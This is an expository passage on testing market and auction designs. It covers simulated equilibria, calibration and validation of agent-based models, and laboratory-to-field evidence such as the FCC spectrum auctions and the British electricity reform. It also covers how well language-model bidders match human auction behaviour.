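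When the runs lead to different outcomes, d'Eon and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range. They advise against treating the most frequent equilibrium as the most plausible, because the choice of algorithm affects which equilibria turn up. If 90 runs out of 100 end at a revenue of 20, that doesn't mean the real auction has a 90% chance of doing so. Reading the frequencies as probabilities would be reasonable only with evidence that real bidders start and learn as the programs do.

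The report should also give the share of runs that settled and describe what happened in the rest. Banchio and Skrzypacz discarded runs that did not settle, which made little difference because nearly all runs settled, but it could matter a lot in other cases. If 60 of 100 runs settle at a revenue of 20 and the other 40 keep cycling around an average of 8, averaging only the settled runs overstates revenue by almost a third.

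That share depends on how the tester defines settling. Banchio and Skrzypacz required each program's preferred bid to stay the same for 1,000 auctions. Rawat required a moving average of revenue to stay within 5% of its final level. Overture's sawtooth bids would fail the first test but could pass the second if the average covered several cycles. A report should therefore state the test used and the length of the runs.

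Even a range as wide as the one in the two-unit example, where revenue can be anything from 0 to 20, is useful because it shows that the rules leave the outcome open, and the designer can change them. With a reserve price of 6 per unit, the worst equilibrium in that example raises 12 instead of 0. The auction then beats the alternative that raises 11 in every equilibrium, so the designer no longer has to predict which equilibrium the bidders will reach. The risk is that the bidders value the units at less than 6, in which case the seller won't sell anything.

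## Calibrating and validating agent-based market models

Researchers can narrow a wide range of simulated outcomes by keeping only the models that match what happened in a real market. They often do this with agent-based models, in which many programs, each following its own rules, together produce the market outcome. How strongly a match supports a model depends on what the researcher compared.

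Checking the code means confirming that the program does what its author intended. In the two-bidder first-price benchmark, bidders who bid half their value should produce average revenue of 0.333, so a program that produces an average of 0.35 over a million auctions has a bug. Calibration fits the model's parameters to observed data, and validation tests the fitted model on data not used in the fitting. Even with correct code and well-calibrated parameters, a model can describe behaviour poorly and fail validation.

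### Matching simulated moments

Few agent-based models come with a formula that links their parameters to the outcome, so researchers calibrate them by trial and error. In the method of simulated moments, they look for parameter values that make the model reproduce certain summary statistics of the data, called moments, such as the average price. *Monte-Carlo Tests for Identification of Stochastic Agent-Based Models* (Zosh, Dhameja and colleagues) describes the steps.

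Suppose the average price in past two-bidder first-price auctions was 0.40, and a researcher assumes that both bidders bid the same fraction k of their value. For each of several values of k, she simulates many auctions and squares the gap between the average simulated price and 0.40. She then chooses the k with the smallest squared gap. If k = 0.5 gives an average price of 0.333, k = 0.6 gives 0.40 and k = 0.7 gives 0.467, she chooses 0.6. To match several statistics (moments) at once, she chooses the k with the smallest sum of squared gaps.

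The method can fail if she is also unsure of the highest possible value. If values range from 0 to V instead of from 0 to 1, the average price is 2kV/3. That average is 0.40 whether bidders bid 60% of their values and V is 1, 50% and V is 1.2, or 75% and V is 0.8. Adding the variance as another moment doesn't help, because all three combinations produce the same distribution of prices.

Zosh and colleagues recommend a test that can reveal this problem. The researcher generates artificial data from the model using chosen parameter values, then checks whether calibrating the model to those data recovers the original values. They tried this on a model of people learning to cooperate and a model of information spreading through a network. They could recover the parameters of both, but accuracy depended heavily on the search algorithm, and the algorithms ranked differently in the two models. Because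 the artificial data come from the model itself, the test can expose unreliable calibration but not incorrect assumptions about behaviour.

### Simulation-based Bayesian inference

Bayesian methods produce a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single best fit. The researcher starts with a prior, which is how likely she thinks each value is before seeing the data. In the simplest version, she draws a value at random from the prior, simulates a dataset as large as the real one, and keeps the value only if the two datasets are similar. After thousands of draws, the values she kept approximate the posterior, which is how likely each value is given the data.

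Suppose the average of 0.40 came from 100 auctions, and her prior for k is uniform between 0.5 and 1. If she accepts a draw whenever its simulated average is within 0.01 of 0.40, she keeps about 6% of draws, nearly all with k between 0.55 and 0.65. A stricter limit makes the estimate more accurate but rejects more draws. With many parameters, almost every draw is rejected, so newer methods train a neural network on the simulated datasets to estimate the posterior directly.

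If V is unknown too, the surviving pairs lie along the curve kV = 0.6. This shows the researcher that the data can't identify k and V separately, which a single best fit would have hidden. If the seller switches to a second-price auction and everyone bids honestly, the three combinations above predict revenue ranging from 0.267 to 0.40. More data from the old auctions would not narrow that range, so any reason to favour one combination over another has to come from the prior.

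### Two models that fit the same history

Both methods choose parameters within one behaviour model, but quite different behaviour models can fit the same data. Suppose a seller has always held first-price auctions for two bidders, with no reserve price, and both have always bid half their value. One researcher assumes they follow a rule of thumb and would bid half under any rules. Another assumes they work out the equilibrium. Both models reproduce every past bid exactly, but they disagree about what happens when the rules change:

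| Rules | Revenue if bidders follow the rule of thumb | Revenue if bidders play the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| First-price, no reserve (the history) | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| First-price, reserve of 0.25 | 0.292 | 0.375 |
| Second-price, no reserve | 0.167 | 0.333 |

With a reserve of 0.25, a rule-of-thumb bidder whose value is below 0.5 bids too low to count. In equilibrium, every bidder whose value is above 0.25 bids at least the reserve. The rule-of-thumb model therefore predicts that the reserve will cut revenue by an eighth, while the equilibrium model predicts that it will raise revenue by an eighth. The rule of thumb is plausible, since most of the advertisers in Alcobendas and Zeithammer's study apparently ignored the reserve price.

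Marks (2004), in *Analysis and Synthesis*, argues that a simulation that reproduces some behaviour shows that its assumptions are sufficient to produce it, but not that they are necessary, because other assumptions might do the same. Marks gives the example of Watson and Crick, who could be confident in their physical model of DNA because it fitted the evidence and other people's experiments had already ruled out most alternatives. Market data seldom rule out so many. Marks also suggests that a researcher interested in conditions that haven't occurred may prefer a model that produces some behaviour never seen in the data, since one that matches history exactly may be overfitted to the accidents of one dataset.

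A good fit to historical data is therefore weak evidence of how a market will perform under new rules. The Lucas critique adds the concern that participants will change their behaviour when the rules change. This matters for work such as the University of Oxford's *Evaluating electricity market design using agent-based modelling*, which calibrated a model to the Texas power market and then ran it under other pricing rules.

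### Replaying a Canadian spectrum auction

*Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (Jalili Shani, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) uses past bids to test a new way of selling spectrum in Canada. The data come from a 2023 clock auction in which 20 bidders won 4,099 licences in the 3800 MHz band. Each region's licences had a separate price.

To infer what the licences were worth to each company, Jalili Shani and colleagues assumed that companies bid myopically, without considering later rounds. Suppose a company asks for two blocks of spectrum at $10 million each, but only one at $11 million. If it is bidding myopically, the second block must be worth between $10 million and $11 million to it. Every round yields inequalities like these. The researchers used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the lowest values that fitted them, with penalties where a company's bids were inconsistent.

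A company that looks ahead might give up the second block to keep the price of the first one low, as in the two-unit auction. The method would then estimate the second block's value at about $10 million, even if it were worth $15 million to the company. The real bids contained hints of this behaviour, because companies sometimes reduced their demand for a product and later raised it again. Jalili Shani and colleagues regard this pattern as typical of strategic bidding, but they smoothed it out of the data before estimating values, which removed some of the evidence against their own assumption.

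They checked the model by replaying the same auction with short-sighted programs that had the estimated values. Four of the five companies examined won exactly the packages they had won in the real auction, and the fifth came close. Simulated revenue was 6% too low, at $1.90 billion instead of $2.03 billion, and the simulation ended after 52 rounds instead of 64.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had chosen values that made each company prefer, as far as possible, the packages it really bid for at the prices it really faced. As long as simulated prices end up near the real ones, the programs should win nearly the same packages. The replay is a useful check on the code, and it shows that the simplifications didn't ruin the result. It can't show that the values are right, because the researchers derived them from the same bids. Jalili Shani and colleagues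 concede that the exercise "comes close to overfitting", but say this isn't a problem because they want to analyse this auction rather than predict others. Testing new rules, though, means predicting a different auction, even if the same companies take part.

In the alternative design, companies choose how quickly they will extend coverage, and prices rise less often for those that promise faster coverage. In the simulation, about a fifth of licences went to companies that chose one of the two faster schedules, and 3.3 million more people gained coverage within five years. Revenue fell by about 16%. The comparison used the same five companies under both designs, so errors in their values may partly cancel out.

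But no company had ever bid for licences with these conditions, so the simulated choices also depend on estimates of what towers and cables would cost. The study tested four sets of cost assumptions but only one model of bidder behaviour. A company that looked ahead might move its demand between fast and slow schedules to hold prices down, which the short-sighted programs never do. In d'Eon and colleagues' clock auctions, short-sighted scripts gave the wrong direction for the effect of a rule change. The Canadian result is best read as a claim about what companies would do if they were short-sighted and had these values and costs.

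### The electricity forecast for England and Wales

Economists disagree about whether power stations should all receive the same price or each be paid its own bid. Rottner (2026) notes in *Watt's better?* that rising electricity prices have reopened the debate. England and Wales switched systems in 2001, after researchers had simulated the change.

From 1990, generators sold electricity through a daily auction called the Pool, which paid every accepted power station the price of the most expensive one needed. In 1998 the regulator proposed replacing the Pool with direct trading, in which each generator would receive the price it asked for. *A Model-Based Comparison of Pool and Bilateral Market Mechanisms for Electricity Trading* (Bower and Bunn, 1999) reports that reformers expected prices to fall by around 10%.

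Bower and Bunn gave each simulated generating company its real power stations, with their 1998 capacities and estimated costs. A company that had sold too little the day before cut its bids by a random percentage. If it had sold enough but its profit hadn't risen, it changed its bids at random. If it had met both goals, it repeated its last decision. Bower and Bunn simulated 750 days of trading under each of four sets of rules. Prices were lowest with daily bids and a common price, as in the Pool, and highest with hourly bids and pay-as-bid pricing, as in the planned reform.

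The simulation also suggested why prices rose under pay-as-bid. When everyone receives the same price, a nuclear station can bid close to zero, be sure of running and still earn the market price. Under pay-as-bid it has to guess that price, and if it guesses too high, it loses the sale to a coal-fired rival. With daily bids, pay-as-bid cut the independent gas-fired stations' share of output from 15.9% to 14.0% and raised the share of National Power, one of the two dominant coal generators, from 22.0% to 23.8%. Hourly bids raised prices further because companies could charge more at times of high demand.

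Bower and Bunn predicted that the new rules would lead to higher prices than the Pool if nothing else changed. They warned in the same paper that prices might fall anyway, because the regulator was making the largest generators sell power stations and new competitors were entering the market. It would be difficult afterwards, they wrote, to tell which change was responsible. By early 2003, wholesale prices had fallen by 40% since the regulator first suggested the reform, but this does not refute their prediction, which assumed that nothing else changed.

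They were right about that difficulty. The regulator argued that prices had started falling before the reform because generators anticipated it. Bower (2002), in *Why Did Electricity Prices Fall in England and Wales?*, found that the reform had no significant effect except by abolishing an extra payment for keeping capacity available. Bower attributed most of the fall to the sale of coal-fired stations, cheaper imported coal and excess capacity.

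Evans and Green (2003), in *Why Did British Electricity Prices Fall after 1998?*, fitted two versions of a statistical model to 78 months of prices. In one, the reform that replaced the Pool could affect prices only once it took effect. In the other, its effect began six months earlier, in October 2000, when the gap between prices and costs suddenly narrowed. Evans and Green suggested that generators had been tacitly colluding and stopped once the Pool had too little time left for them to punish anyone who undercut the rest.

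| Estimate for the Pool's basic energy price | Effect starts April 2001 | Effect starts October 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall due to less concentrated ownership, per megawatt-hour | £6.31 | £0.71 |
| Fall due to more spare capacity | £1.36 | £1.08 |
| Fall due to the reform | No clear effect | £4.00 |
| Share of variation in profit margins explained | 65% | 67% |

The two versions fit almost equally well but lead to opposite conclusions about the reform. Evans and Green leaned towards the October version at the time. In a new paper with the same title, Evans and Green (2005) covered a longer period and simulated competing generators. They concluded that less concentrated ownership had lowered prices significantly but the new trading rules had not.

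This evidence supports Bower and Bunn's forecast that the new rules wouldn't lower prices, but gives little support to their claim that the rules would raise them. Bower's later findings also count against that claim. The mismatch may be partly because their simulation treated the new market as a daily auction, whereas real companies mostly traded directly with one another. *Agent-based simulation* (Bunn and Oliveira, 2001) presented a more detailed model, built before the launch, which included forward trading and the last-minute market for balancing supply and demand.

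### A ladder of tests

Replaying the data used for calibration is the weakest test of a market model. A better test is to calibrate the model on some periods and predict others, because a model that fits only the noise in its calibration data will predict the other periods badly. Jalili Shani and colleagues replayed a 2021 auction as well as the 2023 one, but they estimated new values from the 2021 auction's own bids. Four of the five companies were the same in both years, so a harder test would have been to predict their 2023 bids from their 2021 values, with adjustments for the different licences.

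Predicting new periods under unchanged rules still can't distinguish the rule-of-thumb bidders from the equilibrium bidders, because both models would predict those periods perfectly. To tell them apart, the researcher needs data from a past rule change, which she leaves out of the calibration and then tries to predict. If the seller once introduced a reserve price of 0.25, about 100 auctions with that reserve would be enough to show which model was wrong.

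Real rule changes usually coincide with other changes, as the electricity reform shows. Evans and Green's 2005 simulation covered the periods before and after the reform, but they used it to measure the reform's effect, so it can't also serve as an independent test of their model. The steady relationship they found between simulated and actual prices could have arisen if the reform lowered prices while something missing from the model raised them. A researcher who already knows what happened may also adjust the model until it fits, perhaps without realising it.

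Publishing a forecast before the new rules take effect prevents that. In 2013, Boston's school district proposed several plans to change which schools each family could apply to. Pathak and Shi (2014) published predictions in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* before the results were known. Their models estimated how much families valued different features of a school and used those estimates to predict the families' choices.

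In Pathak and Shi (2021), *How well do structural demand models work?*, the models did not consistently forecast better than a much simpler method, mainly because the researchers had mispredicted who would apply. Once the researchers entered the applicants' actual characteristics, the models consistently did better, and refitting them to post-reform data brought no significant improvement. The model of applicants' behaviour therefore still held after the reform. This is encouraging, but the reform changed which schools were on offer, which is a milder test than a new way of assigning places.

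Bower and Bunn also published before the launch, but their forecast was for a market in which only the trading rules changed, and that never happened. They could have made the forecast easier to check by running the model for several patterns of ownership, so that someone could later compare real prices with the closest match. They could also have highlighted predictions that depended less on the overall price level, such as nuclear stations no longer bidding close to zero.

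The designer of an entirely new mechanism may have no comparable reform to learn from, but most markets have been through smaller changes, such as a new reserve price, a different minimum bid increment or the arrival of another bidder. A model that cannot predict the effects of these smaller changes deserves little trust when the whole format changes.

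## What the move from laboratory to field teaches

A designer with no past reform to learn from can still pay people to try the new format on a small scale. Economists have run such experiments for decades, and they still argue about when behaviour in a small artificial market carries over to a real one. In the notation used earlier,

laboratory outcome = f(R′, E′, B(R′, E′))

In a laboratory experiment, as in a simulation, the tester sets the rules and the environment, but the behaviour comes from real people. A simulation replaces those people too, so every doubt about laboratory evidence also applies to it, along with the doubt about whether the simulated participants behave as real people would.

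### Induced values and parallelism

To check whether an auction sells to the bidder with the highest value, an experimenter has to know every bidder's value. In *Experimental economics* (1976), Vernon Smith set out a way to create these values, which economists call induced values. The experimenter tells a subject that a licence is worth $10 to her and, if she wins it, pays her the difference between $10 and the price. Winning at $7 earns her $3. She only has to care about money, not about licences.

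Smith's *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982) lists the conditions for a valid laboratory market. Subjects must prefer more money to less. Their pay must depend on their decisions in the market and be large enough to outweigh the boredom and effort of working out a good bid. Each subject should know only her own payoffs, so that nobody bids out of envy, pity or a wish to finish first.

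Those four conditions give the experimenter control. The fifth, which Vernon L. Smith called parallelism, is that whatever holds for people and institutions in the laboratory also holds outside it under similar conditions. But a single experiment can't establish which conditions have to be similar.

Most programs easily meet the first four conditions, because the tester writes the payoff formula and a script isn't affected by boredom or envy. Language-model agents meet them less clearly, because testers tell them to maximise profit but don't pay them. Parallelism is no easier to establish for either kind of program than for human subjects.

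### The dispute over laboratory evidence

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, questioned how far laboratory results, mainly from experiments on generosity and fairness, apply outside the laboratory. In the laboratory, a researcher is watching, the stakes are usually small, and the subjects are volunteers, often students. Subjects also bring their own experiences and social norms, which the experimenter can't control. In Levitt and List's model, people weigh money against doing the right thing, and money counts for more as the stakes rise. Levitt and List therefore expect small-stakes experiments to overstate generosity, according to Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics*.

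Colin Camerer, a behavioural economist, replied in 2010 that experimenters can change most of these features when they matter, for instance by raising the stakes or recruiting professionals. He also collected studies that directly compare laboratory and field results. According to *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024), he found that the results agreed in more than 20 of these studies and differed in two.

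Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, give two further comparisons. Camerer found that estimates of loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, differed about as much between the laboratory and the field as they did within each setting. In a review of 13 studies in which students and professionals played the same laboratory games, the professionals came closer to economic theory than the students did in only one.

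These figures are only partly reassuring. The review suggests that using students doesn't make theory look worse than it is, but a professional playing a laboratory game may still behave differently at work. Camerer's count covers the comparisons researchers happened to make, which may not resemble the mechanism a designer has in mind. Al-Ubaydli and List responded in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that nobody could draw strong conclusions without more field experiments linking the laboratory to the settings of interest.

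Camerer also argued that the results of many experiments don't need to carry over to any particular setting, because those experiments aim to uncover general principles. Someone testing a mechanism before launch can't use this defence. Camerer accepted that carrying over is crucial when an experiment is meant to guide policy.

### Direction and size

Kessler and Vesterlund think much of the dispute was about the wrong question. Experimenters expect an effect to have the same direction outside the laboratory, but few expect it to be the same size. Levitt and List largely agreed that the direction would be the same.

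Suppose an outcome Y depends on the factor being tested, X, and on everything else. The size of the effect carries over only if Y changes in proportion to X and the other factors don't alter that proportion. The requirement for the direction to carry over is much weaker. Y must always move the same way when X increases, and the other factors must not reverse that direction.

Adding a third bidder to the first-price benchmark raises average revenue from 0.333 to 0.375 if everyone still bids half their value. In equilibrium, bidders respond to the extra competition by bidding two-thirds of their value, and revenue rises to 0.50. Both behaviour models predict that a third bidder helps the seller, but the predicted gain is four times as large in equilibrium.

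Direction can fail too, and Kessler and Vesterlund describe several cases:

| Question | Laboratory | Field | Difference that helps explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sealed-bid auction raise more than a Dutch auction? | Yes | No | Speed of the clock |
| Do all-pay auctions raise more for charity than other methods? | Yes | No | Donors could stay away |
| Do workers repay generous wages with extra effort? | Often | Less often | The firm's wealth, the value of effort and the choices open to workers |

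In a Dutch auction, the price falls until somebody accepts it. The clocks in the laboratory studies took between 50 seconds and about two minutes to run down. In the field study, the price fell by about 5% a day. Katok and Kwasnica then ran auctions at both speeds in a laboratory and reproduced both results. With a fast clock, the Dutch auction raised less than the sealed-bid auction, and with a slow clock it raised more. They suggested that bidders end a slow auction early because watching it is tedious and takes up their time.

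In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays their bid, including the losers. Theory and laboratory experiments both assumed that all potential donors would take part, but in the field many opted out.

Kessler and Vesterlund conclude that the laboratory method wasn't at fault in these cases, because the experiments had left out an important feature of the real setting. This is a fair defence, since Katok and Kwasnica found the explanation in a laboratory. But a designer who relied on the earlier experiments would still have chosen the wrong format. She can't vary every feature in her tests, but she can vary those that differ most between the test and the real sale, as Katok and Kwasnica did with the clock.

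### Testing the US spectrum auctions

Congress authorised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to auction spectrum in August 1993 and gave it a year to begin. Companies soon lobbied for rules that would favour them, and few of the proposed designs had a track record. *The Results of Some Tests of Mechanism Designs*, by Ledyard, Porter and Rangel, draws on more than 130 test auctions that researchers ran at the California Institute of Technology for the FCC and others while the rules were under discussion.

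Plott (1997), in *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds*, describes how experiments were used to compare broad sets of rules, develop the bidding software, and help run the first auctions and interpret the results.

A central question about the rules was whether to let companies bid on packages of licences. Suppose two licences are worth $1 each to a company separately but $3 together. The company might pay $2 for the first, expecting to get the second for $1. If the price of the second then rises to $2, the company should still buy it, but it loses $1 overall. *Auctioning off the FCC's Crown Jewels* (Nadin, 2008) reports that bidders in the Caltech experiments held back to avoid this loss, which reduced both revenue and efficiency.

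The FCC nevertheless began without package bids. McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie explain in *The Greatest Auction in History* that package auctions are complicated and can also go wrong when small bidders must together outbid a larger one. If one company bids $10 for two licences and two small companies each value one licence at $6, the small companies could win together, but each may wait for the other to raise its bid.

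The software tests had a more immediate effect. Shortly before the first auction, Charles Plott found that the bidding software was flawed, so he and Antonio Rangel, then an undergraduate, built a manual backup. The auction opened on 25 July 1994, and the press celebrated it as a triumph. *How To Build An Auction Machine* (Morett, 2019) gives part of the credit to the experiments, which supplied data missing from the theorists' design.

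It is hard to say how well the laboratory results carried over. With induced values, an experimenter can calculate exactly how often the licences go to the bidders who value them most, but nobody can do this for a real auction because nobody knows the companies' true values. The FCC also ran each sale under only one set of rules, so a successful sale doesn't show that the experiments ranked the alternatives correctly.

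The failures are easier to trace. Bidders in the early auctions made jump bids, which raise the price by far more than the rules require. They also "parked" on licences they didn't want in order to keep the right to bid later, and they retaliated against rivals by bidding on the licences those rivals cared about. Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design* reports that David Porter and Vernon Smith later wrote that these tactics may have surprised the FCC, but that experimenters had seen them many times in laboratories. Both are experimental economists and had an interest in saying so. If they are right, the designers missed a problem that laboratory experiments had already revealed.

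Software problems continued in a later sale. A company trying to bid $18 million for a licence in Virginia submitted the wrong amount and complained that the software made mistakes hard to correct (RCR Wireless, *Bidding Errors in PCS Auction May Add Up to Fines*).

When the FCC developed software for package bids, it had ten economics graduate students test it over three days, playing 20 bidders and placing 6,860 bids. The FCC's *Package Bidding System Arizona Test Results* lists several problems, including one that a bidder could have exploited. A bidder's eligibility limits how much it can bid for, and a bidder who stays inactive is supposed to lose some of it. The students found that eligibility could go up. A simulator that implemented the rules as written would have missed this, because the error was in the software.

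Cybernomics' *Plan and Procedures for the Experimental Testing* offered the students a bounty for each software error and paid them based on how their bids did against other participants'. Paying for relative success breaks Smith's condition about envy and finishing first, since a student can gain by hurting a rival. The results therefore predict ordinary bidding less well, but this way of paying probably helps uncover loopholes.

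The FCC finally used package bids in 2008, for 12 regional licences known as the C block. Jacob Goeree, who had designed the format and tested it on students, said of such experiments that "we know everything because we induce it ourselves". In the real auction, Google had aims that no student shared. It had lobbied for a condition that would force the winner to open its network to any phone or software, and the condition applied only if bids reached $4.6 billion. Bidding on the national package stopped shortly after they did. Nadin thinks Google probably never wanted to run a network. If so, its best result was to lose once bids had reached $4.6 billion, whereas a student who lost earned nothing.

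### A redistribution rule designed on simulated players

Some researchers run simulations first and then experiments with people. Kagel, Lien and Milgrom (2010), in *Ascending Prices and Package Bidding*, predicted that automated bidders would show where a package auction performs well or badly. Their experiments with people supported the prediction.

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues used simulated players to design the mechanism itself. In their game, players start with unequal sums of money and choose how much to put into a common fund. The fund grows, and the mechanism divides it among them. The team first recorded people playing under existing rules and trained neural networks to imitate them. A learning algorithm then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people played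 under the learned rule and under one designed by humans, then voted for one of the two.

The learned rule won the majority vote. According to the University of Exeter (2022), it rewarded players for the share of their starting money they contributed, not the amount. Suppose one player contributes $5 of her $10, another contributes all of her $2, and the fund grows from $7 to $11.20. Dividing the fund in proportion to the amounts contributed gives them $8 and $3.20, while dividing it in proportion to the shares gives them $3.73 and $7.47.

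The final vote matters because the simulated players had learned only from behaviour under the old rules, so the Lucas critique applied to them. The algorithm could also have found a rule that worked only because the networks imitated people badly. If the networks' errors had been serious, the new groups would probably have rejected the rule. Their vote supports ranking one mechanism above the other in this game, but it doesn't show that the networks predicted contributions accurately. A real tax system also differs from the game in every respect that Levitt and List listed.

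Members of the team returned to the approach in *Deep mechanism design* (2025), but a replication by an independent group with its own participants would be stronger evidence.

### Which lessons apply to programs

Programs can do some of the work of laboratory subjects. A tester can connect them to the real bidding software, as the FCC did with its students, and have them place millions of bids. They would find the eligibility error quickly if the tester programmed them to check that eligibility never rises. But the students asked, in one of their notes, why a bidder who had outbid a rival didn't win. A program would flag that result only if the tester had thought to check for it.

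The case for trusting the direction of an effect more than its size is weaker when the participants are programs. Kessler and Vesterlund expect direction to carry over because the same principles of human behaviour apply inside and outside the laboratory. A script may not follow those principles, and simulations with d'Eon and colleagues' short-sighted scripts produced an effect in the wrong direction.

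Laboratory subjects can also do things that nobody planned for. A Dutch auction is strategically the same as a first-price sealed-bid auction, so programs that play the equilibrium will bid the same in both, however slowly the clock runs. Human subjects revealed the effect of clock speed because they can lose patience without an experimenter building that in. Learning programs can surprise their designers too, but if they have to bid, they can't show that donors would stay away.

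People have this advantage only when the experiment's design allows them to use it, which the first all-pay experiments did not. In a later experiment that gave subjects unequal amounts of money, participation fell much as it had in the field.

Researchers who score language-model bidders against published experiments are therefore comparing the models with laboratory subjects. A model that matched those subjects perfectly would bid like a student with a few dollars at stake and would reproduce the laboratory's mistaken ranking of Dutch and sealed-bid auctions.

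## How language-model agents differ from human participants

Before language models, some researchers tried to bring human behaviour into simulations by asking people to write programs that would act for them. They hoped each program would reproduce its author's habits, including mistakes. In *Evaluating the Applicability of Peer-Designed Agents for Mechanism Evaluation*, Elmalech and Sarne (2013) compared 31 programs by computer science students with 150 paid online participants. Each buyer faced eight stores. Buyers knew how likely each price was at each store, but had to pay a parking fee to learn a store's actual price, and could buy only from a store they had checked. One store set its price by one of three rules.

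The comparison measured how much buyers spent, how many stores they checked, and how much the store with the special pricing rule earned. Testing three pricing rules gave nine results, and the programs' average was similar to people's in only three. Even that count is lenient, because averages were treated as different only if the difference was significant at the 0.1% level. Under one pricing rule, the programs matched people on both spending and revenue. Under another, they failed on all three measures, and a tester who had validated them under the first rule would have had no warning of this.

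The students' background doesn't seem to explain the gap, since 50 other computer science students played the game themselves and did about as well as the online participants. Writing a program may change how its author thinks. In *Peer Designed Agents*, Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon (2014) had 36 students play a game against patrolling robots, write a program for it and then play again. Their results changed significantly in 10 of the game's 12 versions, mostly for the better, although some of the improvement may come from practice. However, Mash, Lin and Sarne found in *Peer-Design Agents for Reliably Evaluating Distribution of Outcomes in Environments Involving People* that other such programs could reproduce the range of behaviour in a population.

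### Fidelity and accuracy

In the shopping game, the students' programs made the best possible decision 41.2% of the time, compared with 22.3% for people. People were fairly good at knowing when to stop, but they picked the right store to check first only 10% of the time, no better than chance. The programs did so 40% of the time.

The programs were therefore more accurate than people, meaning that they came closer to the choices that theory recommends. This greater accuracy lowered their fidelity, which is how closely simulated participants match people who face the same rules, on whatever the tester wants to predict.

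Language-model agents and people can deviate equally far from theory but in opposite directions, leading to different revenue for the seller. Suppose an object is worth $100 to every bidder in a second-price auction, so theory predicts that everyone will bid $100. If people bid $110 and agents bid $90, both groups are off by 10%, but the seller collects $110 in an auction among people and $90 in an auction among agents.

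### Five models in seven auction formats

Shah and colleagues measured accuracy in the same way for people and models, so that they could check fidelity by comparing the two. Their measure is the percentage gap between actual and theoretical bids described earlier. As a formula, this scaled mean absolute deviation is

Δ = 100 × E|b − b*| / E[b*]

where b is the actual bid, b* is the bid that theory recommends and E is the average over all bids.

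Published experiments rarely include every bid, so Shah and colleagues rebuilt the human bids from summary figures. Li, for instance, found that about 50% of subjects in a second-price auction bid their true value and 40% bid above it. The researchers generated artificial bids in those proportions and set the size of the overbids so that the average bid was 8% above value, as in the original data. They repeated this 2,000 times with slightly different inputs to see how much each human score could change.

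The table shows the scores, with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash shortened to Claude and Gemini. "Related values" means bidders' values share a common component, and "common value" means the object is worth the same unknown amount to everyone. A dash means there were eight or fewer usable bids.

| Format | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
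| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| First-price, independent values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Clock, rivals' exits hidden | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
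| Clock, rivals' exits visible | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |

The models' errors also differ in size from people's. Excluding the two common-value formats, Claude and Gemini each fell within the plausible human range in two of five formats, GPT-4o in one and the other models in none. Even the close first-price scores are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem, because the human figure comes from auctions with five bidders, while the models bid in groups of three. Bidding one's full value is 25% above equilibrium with five bidders but 50% above it with three.

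The direction of the errors often differs too. In second-price auctions with independent values, about 92% of people's errors were overbids, while 81% of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were underbids. Claude overbid about two-thirds of the time with independent values but mostly underbid with related values. In the related-values auctions, GPT-4o's score was close to people's (10.7 against 9.3), but 80% of people's errors were overbids and 92% of GPT-4o's were underbids.

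The order of the formats matches the human results better. GPT-4o put eight of the ten pairs of formats in the human order and two in the opposite order, which gives a Kendall's tau (a rank correlation) of (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. Claude and Gemini scored 0.67 on the four formats for which they had enough bids. First-price auctions were harder than second-price ones for all three models, and clock auctions were easier than sealed-bid ones wherever there were enough data.

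For GPT-4o, tau stayed positive in all 2,000 re-draws of the model's bids and the human reconstruction. Errors in the individual scores are therefore unlikely to explain the agreement. But the comparison covers only five formats, and about 12% of random orderings of five formats would match the human order at least as well as GPT-4o's did.

People bid more honestly in a sealed second-price auction when the instructions describe it as a clock. Shah and colleagues also tested whether three language models would respond the same way. Measured by the share of bids within 2% of value, only GPT-4o did, with its share rising from 28% to 45%. Claude's share fell from 28% to 7%, though the researchers count its result as a success because its average error fell slightly. Gemini's share fell from 62% to 37%. The researchers say Gemini was already bidding well and had little room to improve, but that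 would not explain a decline.

### More capable models as stand-ins for people

GPT-5-mini bid almost at equilibrium, so there were hardly any errors to rank in the private-value formats. In the clock auctions, it stated the best strategy instead of answering "stay" or "exit" at each price, and it never completed a run. A designer who relied on it would see no reason to prefer a clock auction to a sealed-bid auction, although the difference matters for people.

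Less capable models don't necessarily behave more like people either. Llama-3-8B, the smallest model, made large errors, and its results ranked the three sealed-bid private-value formats in the opposite order to people's. The models of intermediate capability were the most useful. Even GPT-5-mini made substantial errors with common values. In that setting, all five models, like people, did worse under first-price rules.

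The three models that matched the human order date from 2024 and early 2025. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models in a market modelled on an experiment with people that Vernon Smith published in 1962. The market has 11 buyers and 11 sellers, who each know only their own limit price and can trade one unit per round. In equilibrium, they make six trades at $2.00. The table shows the percentage by which prices strayed from $2.00 and the share of possible gains that traders captured. Each model's figures are averages over ten runs.

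| Traders | Price deviation, round 1 | Price deviation, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Gains captured, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith's experiment) | 11.8% | 3.5% | 6 | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 4.1 | 72% |

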